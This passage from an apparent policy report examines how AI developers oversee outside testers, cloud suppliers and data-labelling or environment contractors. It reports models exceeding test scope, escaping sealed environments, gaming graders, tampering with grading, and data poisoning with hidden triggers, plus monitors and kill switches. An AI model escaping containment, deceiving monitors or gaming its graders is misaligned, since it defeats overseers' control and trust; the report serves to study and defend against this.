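- Scope: every prompt states what the model may attack, what it may do and which networks are off limits. These limits should be instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
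- Live monitoring: software follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope, the software alerts a person and ends the exercise.

The first condition alone would have prevented the Irregular incidents, provided the tester actually tested the connection. Live monitoring needs to cover a model's actions as well as its reasoning. Anthropic tried separate monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

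OpenAI's response was less specific. On 4 August, OpenAI listed the parts of its approach to outside testing that it would review over the following weeks. The list contains no rules, but it includes a few topics that Anthropic's conditions leave out. The table compares both with the steps that high-hazard industries follow when they use contractors.

| Step | Anthropic's conditions | Topics for OpenAI's review |
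|---|---|---|
| Select | Not covered | Not covered |
| Share hazards | General explanation of why hacking tests are risky | How to identify higher-risk tests |
| Agree who does what | Tester carries out most tasks; no written division of work | How to agree on scope |
| Control access | No internet by default; access keys kept outside the test environment | Isolation, credentials, and requests for internet access or reduced safeguards |
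| Supervise | Tester monitors each run and ends it if necessary | Monitoring and conditions for stopping |
| Report incidents | Monitoring software alerts a person; no stated duty to tell Anthropic | Notification and escalation |
| Evaluate the contractor | Not covered | Not covered |
| Keep records | Not covered | Not covered |

Private contracts between developers and testers may fill some of these gaps. On the public evidence, though, both companies concentrated on the test itself and did much less about choosing testers, judging their work over time or keeping track of what they did.

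SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a tester may discover months later that it set up a test wrongly. The client then needs to know whether its own runs used the faulty setup. The commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", much as software companies record which version they installed, with what settings, and who approved it. Anthropic's first search would probably have found the January incident if the company had had a reliable list of which runs had internet access.

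The conditions also don't require Anthropic to brief testers on what it knows about a particular model. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same reckless behaviour in system cards, the reports it publishes on its models. A developer could warn a testing firm about known hazards, as a chemical plant does with its welders. For example, it could tell the firm that a new model tends to ignore limits when it gets stuck. This would not have been enough in July, since Anthropic admits that its own pre-release checks had not revealed anything this severe.

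Anthropic's conditions also lack a flow-down clause, which would require a testing firm to pass its duties on to its subcontractors. These may include companies that rent it servers or sell it monitoring software.

A promised white paper and an independent investigation could answer some of the remaining questions. Irregular promised the white paper, on running hacking tests safely, and OpenAI said it would take part, but the paper doesn't appear to have come out by early December 2026. For METR's independent investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, Anthropic announced an agreement in September giving METR wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes, it covered a different subject. METR doesn't seem to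 have published any findings on the incidents yet.

### A client's control and a tester's independence

The Irregular case is a reason for developers to supervise their testers more closely. But people trust an outside test partly because the developer didn't run it, and a developer with enough control over a tester could make its model look safer than it is.

In principle, a developer can control how a test is run without controlling what the tester concludes. A chemical plant can make a safety inspector wear a helmet and stay out of certain areas, but it shouldn't edit the inspector's report.

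According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic has since given six METR employees office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly dispute those cuts.

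Most testers have weaker rights. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes outside evaluators of frontier models need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. But evaluators in the lowest of its three access tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, so they are not fully independent by its own standard.

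Two METR reports show how differently such terms can work in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto or cut any of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic left the main conclusions unchanged but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to protect information that could help competitors. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind the conclusions on trust. METR could still tell readers about the cuts and describe much of the missing material in general terms.

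Testers can also depend on developers financially. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for its evaluation work, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them. A developer could still withdraw that access. Irregular is a business with a few very large customers, and it has to keep their secrets. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients. Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then. It also wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from all the relevant customers, but The Blaze dates that post to 14 August, five weeks before Google's confirmation.

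Irregular may have had no right to reveal a client's incident. A contract could require the client to disclose serious incidents within a fixed period and allow the tester to disclose them if the client doesn't, so that the public wouldn't have to wait for the slowest client.

Control and independence are harder to separate when a safety rule changes what the test measures. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may get a lower score than it should. Irregular and AISI defend internet access in some tests for this reason. Under Anthropic's conditions, a tester that wants internet access for a pre-release model has to work out with Anthropic whether the test can go ahead safely. Anthropic would have a legitimate reason to refuse, but a refusal might also make its model look less dangerous.

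METR's agreement suggests a way to handle this. The tester could decide what access a sound test requires, the developer could refuse that access on stated safety grounds, and the tester could publish the refusal along with the score. The developer's board and the public would then know that a low score came from a restricted test.

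## Cloud and software suppliers

A cloud company may house a developer's model from the start of training until the developer retires it, whereas a testing firm has the model for a few days. The cloud company's technicians have physical access to the machines that hold the weights, and its engineers maintain the software that the developer's own software runs on. Cloud contracts divide security work between the cloud company and the developer under an arrangement known as the shared responsibility model.

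### Security of the cloud and security in it

When organisations first moved their work onto rented computers, they often didn't know whether they or the cloud company was accountable for a break-in. The shared responsibility model came out of that confusion, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026). The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the virtualisation layer, which is software that splits a physical computer into "virtual machines". The customer secures whatever it runs on them. *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, by engineers at the cloud company Oracle, calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud.

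Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides responsibility between provider and customer according to the type of service. A customer that rents bare machines is responsible for the operating system and everything above it. On a rented platform, the provider manages the operating system. With finished software, the provider runs the whole application, but the customer still controls who can use it, what data goes in and which settings apply.

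A developer that trains models on rented machines is still responsible for most of the security work. Microsoft tells customers who build their own models on its Azure cloud that it provides the infrastructure and they manage the security of their models, data and applications.

Responsibility for a theft of a developer's model weights depends on how the thief got them. If a data centre technician stole a drive, the provider's physical security failed, but if an engineer at the developer left a storage folder open to the internet, the developer is at fault. Both companies failed if the technician stole a drive that the developer forgot to encrypt. A contract that only calls security "shared" does not establish which company has to fix each failure.

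The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, tried to rule out that kind of contract in its AI Shared Responsibility Framework of May 2026. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) reports that the framework requires exactly one accountable party for each activity. The framework has one layer for cloud platforms and a new one for model providers, according to the coalition's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong*.

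"Accountable" has a narrower meaning here than in aviation. A cloud company can be solely accountable to the developer for physical security, but the developer is still accountable to everyone else if its model weights are leaked or stolen.

### Who does what on rented machines

The table shows the usual division of responsibility for a developer that rents machines to train its own model. Large developers negotiate their own contracts, most of which are confidential, so the division may differ at particular sites.

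| Layer | Cloud company | Developer | What is often unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Guards, locks, visitor lists, power | Chooses the sites | Whether the developer may inspect, especially if the cloud company leases the building |
| Chips and servers | Installs, repairs and scraps them | Chooses the type | Who checks that a broken drive doesn't leave the site with weights on it |
| Virtualisation | Maintains and patches it | Runs its own systems on top | Who looks for ways a model could break out |
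| Network | Cables, routers, outer boundary | Rules on what may connect | Who tests that a sealed cluster really is sealed |
| Encryption keys | Supplies hardware and services that store them | Decides who and what may use them | Whether the cloud company's staff could ever use one |
| Model weights | Storage only | Encryption, access, record of copies | Backups, and copies left behind when a contract ends |
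| Monitoring | Its own hardware, network and staff | The model and the developer's staff | Who combines the two sets of records |
| Shutdown | Can cut power, network or account | Stops jobs with its own software | Whether the cloud company must act if the developer can't or won't |

Capable models make it harder to assign responsibility for the virtualisation layer. Cloud companies built it mainly to stop one customer from breaking into another's machines, but AI developers also use virtual machines to contain a model. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among its red-teaming agents' findings. On rented machines, a flaw like that could be in software the cloud company maintains, and the developer could be the first to discover it. A sensible contract would set deadlines for the developer to report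 the flaw and for the cloud company to fix it.

The failure at Irregular, where each company misunderstood what the other had set up, could also happen at the network layer. OpenAI now relies partly on "network and cloud perimeters" to cut its whole training cluster off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to get out. This is a good way to test a network when responsibility for it is divided between companies, because it can reveal an open connection regardless of which company left it open.

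### Weights in a supplier's building

The EU Code's security commitment covers a developer's models and their physical infrastructure, with no general exception for rented sites. The European Commission's text sets out what the developer should do with unreleased weights:

- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores them
- control access to those devices, with an alert if anyone copies weights to a device outside the developer's management
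- encrypt them in transit and in storage, as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security and keys on a dedicated security chip
- decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep its contents
- use confidential computing where appropriate
- limit physical access to data centres to people who need it, and inspect the sites regularly for unauthorised people and devices.

These duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A developer that stops using a cloud company must therefore make sure that no copy of the weights remains on that company's systems.

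A model's weights must be decrypted before it can run, so encryption alone doesn't protect them while they are in use. Confidential computing protects them with hardware that creates an area the machine's other software, including the cloud company's, can't read. Before the developer's system releases the decryption key, the hardware sends it a signed report on the software running in that area. If an administrator at the cloud company has altered that software, the report doesn't match the expected software and the developer's system withholds the key. The method depends on the chip being sound, and someone with long, unsupervised access to the hardware may be able to defeat it, so guards and locks are still needed.

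A developer may struggle to show that it meets some of these duties, such as keeping the register, at a site it doesn't run. A cloud customer typically sees a named storage volume in a particular region, not the drives behind it, and the provider may keep several copies in case a drive fails. The developer could ask the provider for a list of devices. Otherwise, the Code lets it use an alternative that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the choice in its Model Report. A complete record of encryption keys might work, since a stolen copy is of little use to someone who can't decrypt it.

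Physical inspection is harder to replace. The developer needs either a contractual right to visit or a report from someone who has been inside, and cloud companies' certificates and audit reports only partly meet that need. Under the Code, developers should include any available external security reviews in the Model Report, but only as far as confidentiality duties allow. A cloud company that insists on confidentiality could therefore keep the AI Office from seeing the best evidence about its buildings.

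The Code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have or "might reasonably obtain" access to unreleased weights. Read literally, this could include a cloud company's administrators, and few cloud companies would let a customer vet their staff. If good encryption prevents administrators from obtaining a readable copy of the weights, the developer can reasonably argue that the rule doesn't cover them, though the argument is weaker for staff who manage the encryption keys.

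Reporting also depends on the supplier. After a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, the developer has up to five days from becoming aware of its model's involvement to send the AI Office a first report. If the cloud company discovers the theft but investigates for three weeks before telling the developer, the developer can report more than three weeks after the discovery without breaking the rule. A contract can shorten this delay by requiring the supplier to notify the developer of a suspected breach within, say, 24 hours.

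### Several clouds and few published details

The largest independent developers rent computing from more than one company. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, while Amazon remained its main training partner. A month later, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. OpenAI, long a Microsoft customer, signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November 2025 and also buys from Oracle and others. Google DeepMind's supplier is its parent company, which owns the machines it trains on.

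Using several clouds protects a developer from one supplier's failure or price rise, but it adds sites to the register and interfaces to manage. One provider might report a breach within a day and another within a week. A form of confidential computing that works on one company's chips may be unavailable on another's. Because a thief has to break into only one site, the developer needs one person who knows the weakest terms across all its providers.

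Cloud companies publish general charts like Microsoft's, and developers describe their own safeguards, but the division of work at particular rented sites is mostly set out in private contracts. In June 2026, Chuvala published a mapping of Anthropic to the coalition's framework on a personal website, describing it in a heading as the piece nobody had written yet.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full list of sites and security measures would help attackers. Developers could still publish which company is responsible for each layer and whether the developer can inspect it, since this would tell attackers very little if locations were left out.

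### Who can stop a dangerous run

The most detailed public account of a shutdown system is OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026. Control Room is a central service that tracks the work OpenAI's research models are doing and can cut off their output. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as an evaluation, and the job gets an identification number from Control Room.
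2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the engine refuses.

The refusal takes effect within 35 seconds of the order. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, which occurs because the engines use recently stored permissions to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse all requests. At launch this applied to all research jobs using frontier models, and OpenAI was extending it to the rest.

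OpenAI put the control in the engine because researchers constantly rewrite their jobs' code, while only a few versions of the engine code are in use. A stopped job's own code may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model through these engines, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The system doesn't cover the models that serve customers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI has a separate way to take those down.

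The 35 seconds are counted from when the order is given, and deciding to give it can take much longer. In September 2026 a model in training found a gap in its sealed environment and used it to query an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. The automatic stop that OpenAI expected didn't happen. Staff were unsure whether to end the run, so a faster way to shut it down would have made little difference, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

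OpenAI describes Control Room as covering "our research infrastructure". Neither this phrase nor Diario TI's account distinguishes rented machines from owned ones. The system probably covers both, because OpenAI rents a great deal of computing and Control Room works through OpenAI's own software, which can run in other companies' buildings. Control Room would not stop a thief who ran stolen weights on an engine without the check. OpenAI continually searches for such engines, but it can do so only on its own systems.

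No published contract or policy appears to require a cloud company to stop a dangerous training run. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the alerts go to OpenAI's own teams. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI itself decided to halt research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and it reviewed each one individually before letting it resume.

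Proposed shutdown duties have mostly not become law. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a covered model. Senate Bill 53, which California passed a year later, has no such requirement. The UK government rejected a "kill switch" amendment to its cybersecurity bill, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by a software executive. The piece also points out that the EU AI Act's article on the most capable models doesn't mention a shutdown button.

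Cloud companies have the right to cut customers off in some circumstances. Amazon's standard cloud agreement, for example, lets it suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to its services or to anyone else. This would probably cover a developer whose model was attacking outside computers from rented machines, but probably not one whose model was only learning dangerous skills. A developer with a multibillion-dollar contract may also have negotiated different terms.

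The cloud company could still stop a run if an attacker, or the model, had taken over the developer's own controls. The people making that decision would also have no release date to meet. But the cloud company usually can't tell what a run is doing, and confidential computing prevents it from finding out, so it could easily halt a harmless run or miss a dangerous one.

The cloud company is therefore better suited to acting as a backup than to judging safety. An interface agreement could require it to cut the network or the power when a named person at the developer asks, and to cut the network without waiting for a request if data starts leaving a cluster that is supposed to be offline. The two companies could rehearse this, much as offshore crews practise emergency shutdowns.

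TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants kill switches built into the hardware. When a developer rents machines from a cloud company, it would be important for the two to agree in advance which of them could use the switch, because the developer runs the model but the cloud company usually owns the chips.

### Anthropic's business software

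Developers also buy ordinary software for sales, recruitment and office work. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered the company's business systems through such software, as part of a programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days without success, and its AI agents then found a way in within 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages.

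Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

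The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Inc. Russia, retelling a Washington Post story, reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Cathedral sells security services and benefits from a dramatic finding, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to play down the intrusion. Neither disputes that Cathedral got in through suppliers' software.

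Under the shared responsibility model, the suppliers had to fix flaws in that software, while Anthropic had to decide what each product could access. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with outside software suppliers. Anthropic switched off the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. A supplier's confirmation is weaker evidence than an independent test, but the response was quick. Anthropic could switch the services off because a company can do without a sales tool for a few days.

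The weights were not exposed, but some of the accessible internal messages concerned Anthropic's most advanced models, and a spy could learn a lot about how to build or attack a model from its developers' conversations. Access can also pass through a longer chain of companies. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes one such case, which involved the data contractor Mercor. Anthropic's review of "major contracts" would probably miss a small subscription to office software, so a better test for which contracts to review is what the product can read.

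### When the supplier is an investor or a rival

A developer has few cloud companies to choose from, and leaving one is hard. Suppliers commit capacity years ahead, and moving to a different kind of chip means rewriting and retesting a lot of software, so in practice the developer has to get the safety terms it wants before it signs a contract.

Cloud suppliers often also invest in the developers they serve. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside their computing deal. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also build their own models.

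A cloud company that has invested in a developer has good reason to protect the developer's weights, since a theft would reduce the value of its stake. It has much less reason to interrupt a training run that could produce a best-selling model. A cloud company that competes with the developer might be too willing to interrupt a run, or might want to see what is on the machines. There is no public evidence that a cloud company has abused its position in either way. Still, giving a competitor a broad right to stop any run it considers dangerous would be risky, which is another reason to tie the right to a request from the developer or to something both companies can measure.

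Some developers also have bargaining power. A cloud company that has built data centres for one customer depends on that customer too, and a developer spending tens of billions of dollars can ask for inspections, prompt notice of breaches and control of its own encryption keys. The start-up with 40 employees in the earlier example probably has to accept the standard terms, but it can still encrypt its weights and hold the keys outside the cloud company's control. This takes some engineering but doesn't require the supplier's agreement.

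## Data-labelling and fine-tuning contractors

Data-labelling and fine-tuning contractors have much more influence on what a model learns than the cloud company that stores it does, because they supply the answers, ratings and graders that shape its behaviour during training. A fault in their work can become part of the model, and the developer can't easily remove it.

### What these firms supply

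Many contractors sell ratings of AI models' answers. A worker reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If tired workers keep choosing the more confident answer without checking it, the main model learns to sound confident.

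Workers also write answers for the model to imitate, some of which require specialist knowledge. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* attributes much of the recent improvement in models to data from experts in fields such as radiology and corporate law, since developers have already collected most of the public web. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing recruit these experts. A developer that buys radiology data because it employs no radiologists will struggle to spot errors in it.

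Other contractors build training environments or carry out fine-tuning themselves and deliver a changed model.

| Product | Example of a fault | Possible effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Workers prefer confident answers without checking them | It sounds sure of itself when it is wrong |
| Written examples | A worker pastes in another chatbot's answer | It copies that chatbot's mistakes |
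| Expert data | The answer key is wrong | Training penalises the right answer |
| Training environments | The grader accepts a program that doesn't work | It learns to satisfy graders rather than do the task |
| Fine-tuning runs | The examples include almost no refusals | It loses some of its safety training |

Someone could also plant a fault in the data on purpose. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to give a hidden trigger to both a small model and one twenty times larger. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, and the researchers put the documents in the main training data rather than in data supplied by a contractor. Still, the result suggests that an attacker may need to corrupt only a tiny share of a large dataset.

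### Layers of subcontracting

SOMO found almost 500 labelling and data-collection companies in a business database. It also identified at least 30 intermediaries used by five large technology companies, but this count is probably too low because it relies on public sources. Silva reports in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon appears to use 18 of these intermediaries, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the work happens elsewhere.

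Some intermediaries, such as Sama, are outsourcing firms with offices and employees. Others, such as Scale AI, run online platforms where people work from home as independent contractors and are paid by the task. There may be more companies between the developer and the workers. Arends describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens.

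Outsiders can rarely trace the chains of subcontractors that label data. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which labelling services they used for their models, according to Silva, and Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* reports that such secrecy is normal. A developer may not know the whole chain either, unless a flow-down clause in its contract requires each firm to identify its subcontractors.

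The contractors often depend on very few clients. Silva found cases in which one technology company provided between 14% and 48% of a labelling firm's revenue. A firm in that position may accept a deadline too short for careful work and hesitate to report problems in work it has already delivered.

Developers can change suppliers quickly. After Meta announced in June 2025 that it was buying 49% of Scale AI, Google ended its work with Scale, reportedly so that Meta couldn't learn about Google's plans. That was a reasonable way to protect secrets, but a developer that changes supplier loses its record of which workers and teams are reliable.

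### Following a delivery

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to label 20,000 pairs of answers to questions about medicines. For each pair, the contractor's workers must pick the better answer and mark any answer that could endanger a patient.

The first step is to write instructions that settle questions such as whether a cautious answer is better than a more useful one, because otherwise each worker will decide alone. To test the instructions, the developer could have its own pharmacist and a few of the contractor's workers label the same 200 pairs of answers. Where they disagree, the instructions are probably unclear.

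The contractor then selects workers, and for this job it should check that they have pharmaceutical training and test them on questions with known answers. It should keep slipping such questions into the work, because someone who passed the test may later get tired, share their account or use a chatbot to answer. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers hired for the study to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model.

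Next, two people label each pair separately, and a more senior worker decides when they disagree. If each labeller gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1%. But mistakes often have a common cause. For example, if the instructions give the wrong maximum dose of a drug, both workers will approve the same dangerous answer.

The share of items on which two workers agree can also look better than it is. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

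κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two workers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each worker marks 90% of answers as safe, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The workers therefore agree little more than chance would predict about which answers are dangerous, which is what the developer most needs to know.

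The developer tests the delivery before accepting it. The developer, not the contractor, should draw the sample, and someone who hasn't seen the contractor's labels should label it again. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 59 pairs has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Sampling is much worse at finding sabotage. If someone has corrupted 20 of the 20,000 pairs, even a sample of 300 has only about a one in four chance of including any of them. The developer could also compare the behaviour of a small model trained with the new batch to that of one trained without it, though this won't reveal a trigger that nobody thinks to try.

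The developer needs to be able to trace each label. Its record should include a code for the worker, the version of the instructions, the date, the batch and every training run that used the label. If the instructions turn out to contain an error, such as a wrong drug dose, the developer can then find all the labels made under them and the models trained on those labels. Every subcontractor has to pass these records on, or the developer cannot trace labels past the first intermediary.

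The contractor can recruit, train and schedule the workers and do the first round of checks. To be an intelligent customer, the developer should itself approve the instructions, write some of the known-answer questions, draw the sample, decide whether to accept the batch, and record where the batch went. A developer with no pharmacist can hire one, as long as that person doesn't work for the contractor.

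A Kenyan labour organiser told Arends that accuracy scores help determine workers' income and whether they keep their jobs. If the score measures agreement with colleagues, a worker who spots a wrong dose that colleagues missed can lose money by marking the answer as wrong. Workers need a way to question an instruction without lowering their score.

### How often labels are wrong

Published error rates come mostly from datasets that researchers can inspect. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets. Most of those labels recorded something simple, such as what a picture showed.

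People can reasonably prefer different answers from a chatbot, so disagreement between the contractors who judge them isn't always error. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained an early assistant with about 40 contractors, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time on which answer was better.

Specialist questions can have much higher error rates. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions that experts wrote for a nonprofit and the data contractor Scale AI. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse found that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. A later review for the exam's makers estimated about 18%. Either rate would be a serious problem in an answer key used for training.

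None of these figures measures work that a contractor delivered to a frontier developer under a contract with acceptance checks. Developers seldom publish figures on such work, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is better than the work measured here.

### Faults in training environments

There is more evidence on automatic graders, because researchers can run them thousands of times and try to fool them. The three main faults in a training environment are a grader that accepts wrong work, a grader that rejects correct work, and an answer left where the model can find it.

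*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks in which a model works on a computer by typing commands. The researchers told three leading models to pass each task without solving it, and the models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). Another model judged which passes were cheats, and a manual check of the first 49 affected environments found no false alarms.

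Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, shows that the share of tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions depends heavily on which model is looking for them. Rajan had models search for such solutions to 49 programming tasks and ran each one they found alongside the correct solution to confirm that it behaved differently. An older model succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and a newer one on 57.8%. An environment that was safe to use with an older model may therefore not be safe with a newer one.

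Many of these tasks came from tests of finished models, but Rajan also examined programs that developers had used as training examples because they passed the tests. Of 873 such programs that differed from the correct solution, the main review judged 6.9% to be wrong, and other ways of counting gave 6.4% to 10.5%. One program detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. All the reviewers were AI models, so they could share blind spots, but they were judging differences seen when the programs ran.

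Graders can also reject correct work. According to Rajan, an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from a well-known programming benchmark found that at least 59.4% of the tasks rejected correct solutions. This may be dangerous in training, because if honest work can't pass, a model can raise its score only by cheating. Anthropic has found that environments that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour in its models.

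### Anthropic's freeze and its 80 flawed environments

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview because the model had started gaming its graders. For example, it wrote notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that didn't mention one. By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that ran them.

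During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production training for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. The people in charge of each flagged environment had to test and repair it, and it had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it again. Anthropic hasn't said whether contractors built any of these environments.

Anthropic's automated monitors had caught some of the faults, but human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms. The company is now making warnings harder to dismiss. A sensible rule would bar whoever built or ordered an environment from dismissing warnings about it.

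To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own grading and to give advice on making biological weapons if a grader seemed to want that. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved to the same degree.

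The experiment shows that flawed environments can teach models much more than a few programming tricks. It doesn't show how much harm one bad environment does among thousands of good ones, because Anthropic picked these 80 for their flaws. Rajan mentions another experiment, on simple Python problems, in which leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 points. Both results could be right, because the second experiment measured programming skill, not behaviour. A developer that tracked only its models' scores could therefore miss the damage.

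### Buying environments from outside firms

Developers buy training environments. TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, and that labelling firms such as Surge AI and Mercor were moving into the business. Very little is public about what buyers check before they pay.

The closest evidence is what developers publish about environments that anyone can download. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training the model of the same name, lists faults in several of them. One revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, another left the real solution in the project's history, where the model could look it up, and a third included problems with no text. The model's developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during training, even though they had audited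 them beforehand.

Other developers describe similar precautions. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports removing old solutions from each environment, blocking attempts to fetch them, checking the model's work, and excluding confirmed cheating from training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes adversarial testing before and during training.

A buyer could build an acceptance test from these methods:

1. Submit the correct solution, which should pass.
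2. Submit an empty answer and a plainly wrong one, which should fail.
3. Search the files, project history and error messages for leaked answers.
4. Tell the strongest available model to pass without solving the task, and run anything that passes against the correct solution.
5. Repeat the fourth step whenever a stronger model is about to train on the environment.

These checks needn't cost much. Rajan spent about $14 on model use for the checks on 49 tasks, and about $73 for the two sets of training data. Frontier environments may be longer and more complicated, but checking them would probably still cost little compared with training on them.

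Repairs to an environment need to be tested too. Rajan found that 61.9% of the new tests a model wrote to close loopholes also rejected the correct solution. A contractor that repairs an environment in a hurry could replace a grader that accepts cheating with one that a model can pass only by cheating.

The contract also has to cover what happens after the developer accepts an environment, since *Avalon-M1*'s developers found that the real test came during training. It could require the contractor to repair faults within a few days, while the developer stops using the environment and sends examples of the model's cheating. The developer may not want to share these examples because they reveal what its model can do, so the two companies should agree on what will be shared before training begins.

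### Tuning for a developer and tuning as a customer

A fine-tuning contractor changes a model on the developer's behalf, and the developer decides whether to release the result. A customer may do the same technical work, for example so that the model can answer questions about the customer's products, but the customer is in charge of it and may offer the result under its own name.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A developer that hires a firm to fine-tune its model is therefore still the provider, however much of the training the firm does.

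The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power as a guide to when a customer that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. This happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The customer's duties then generally cover only the modification. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

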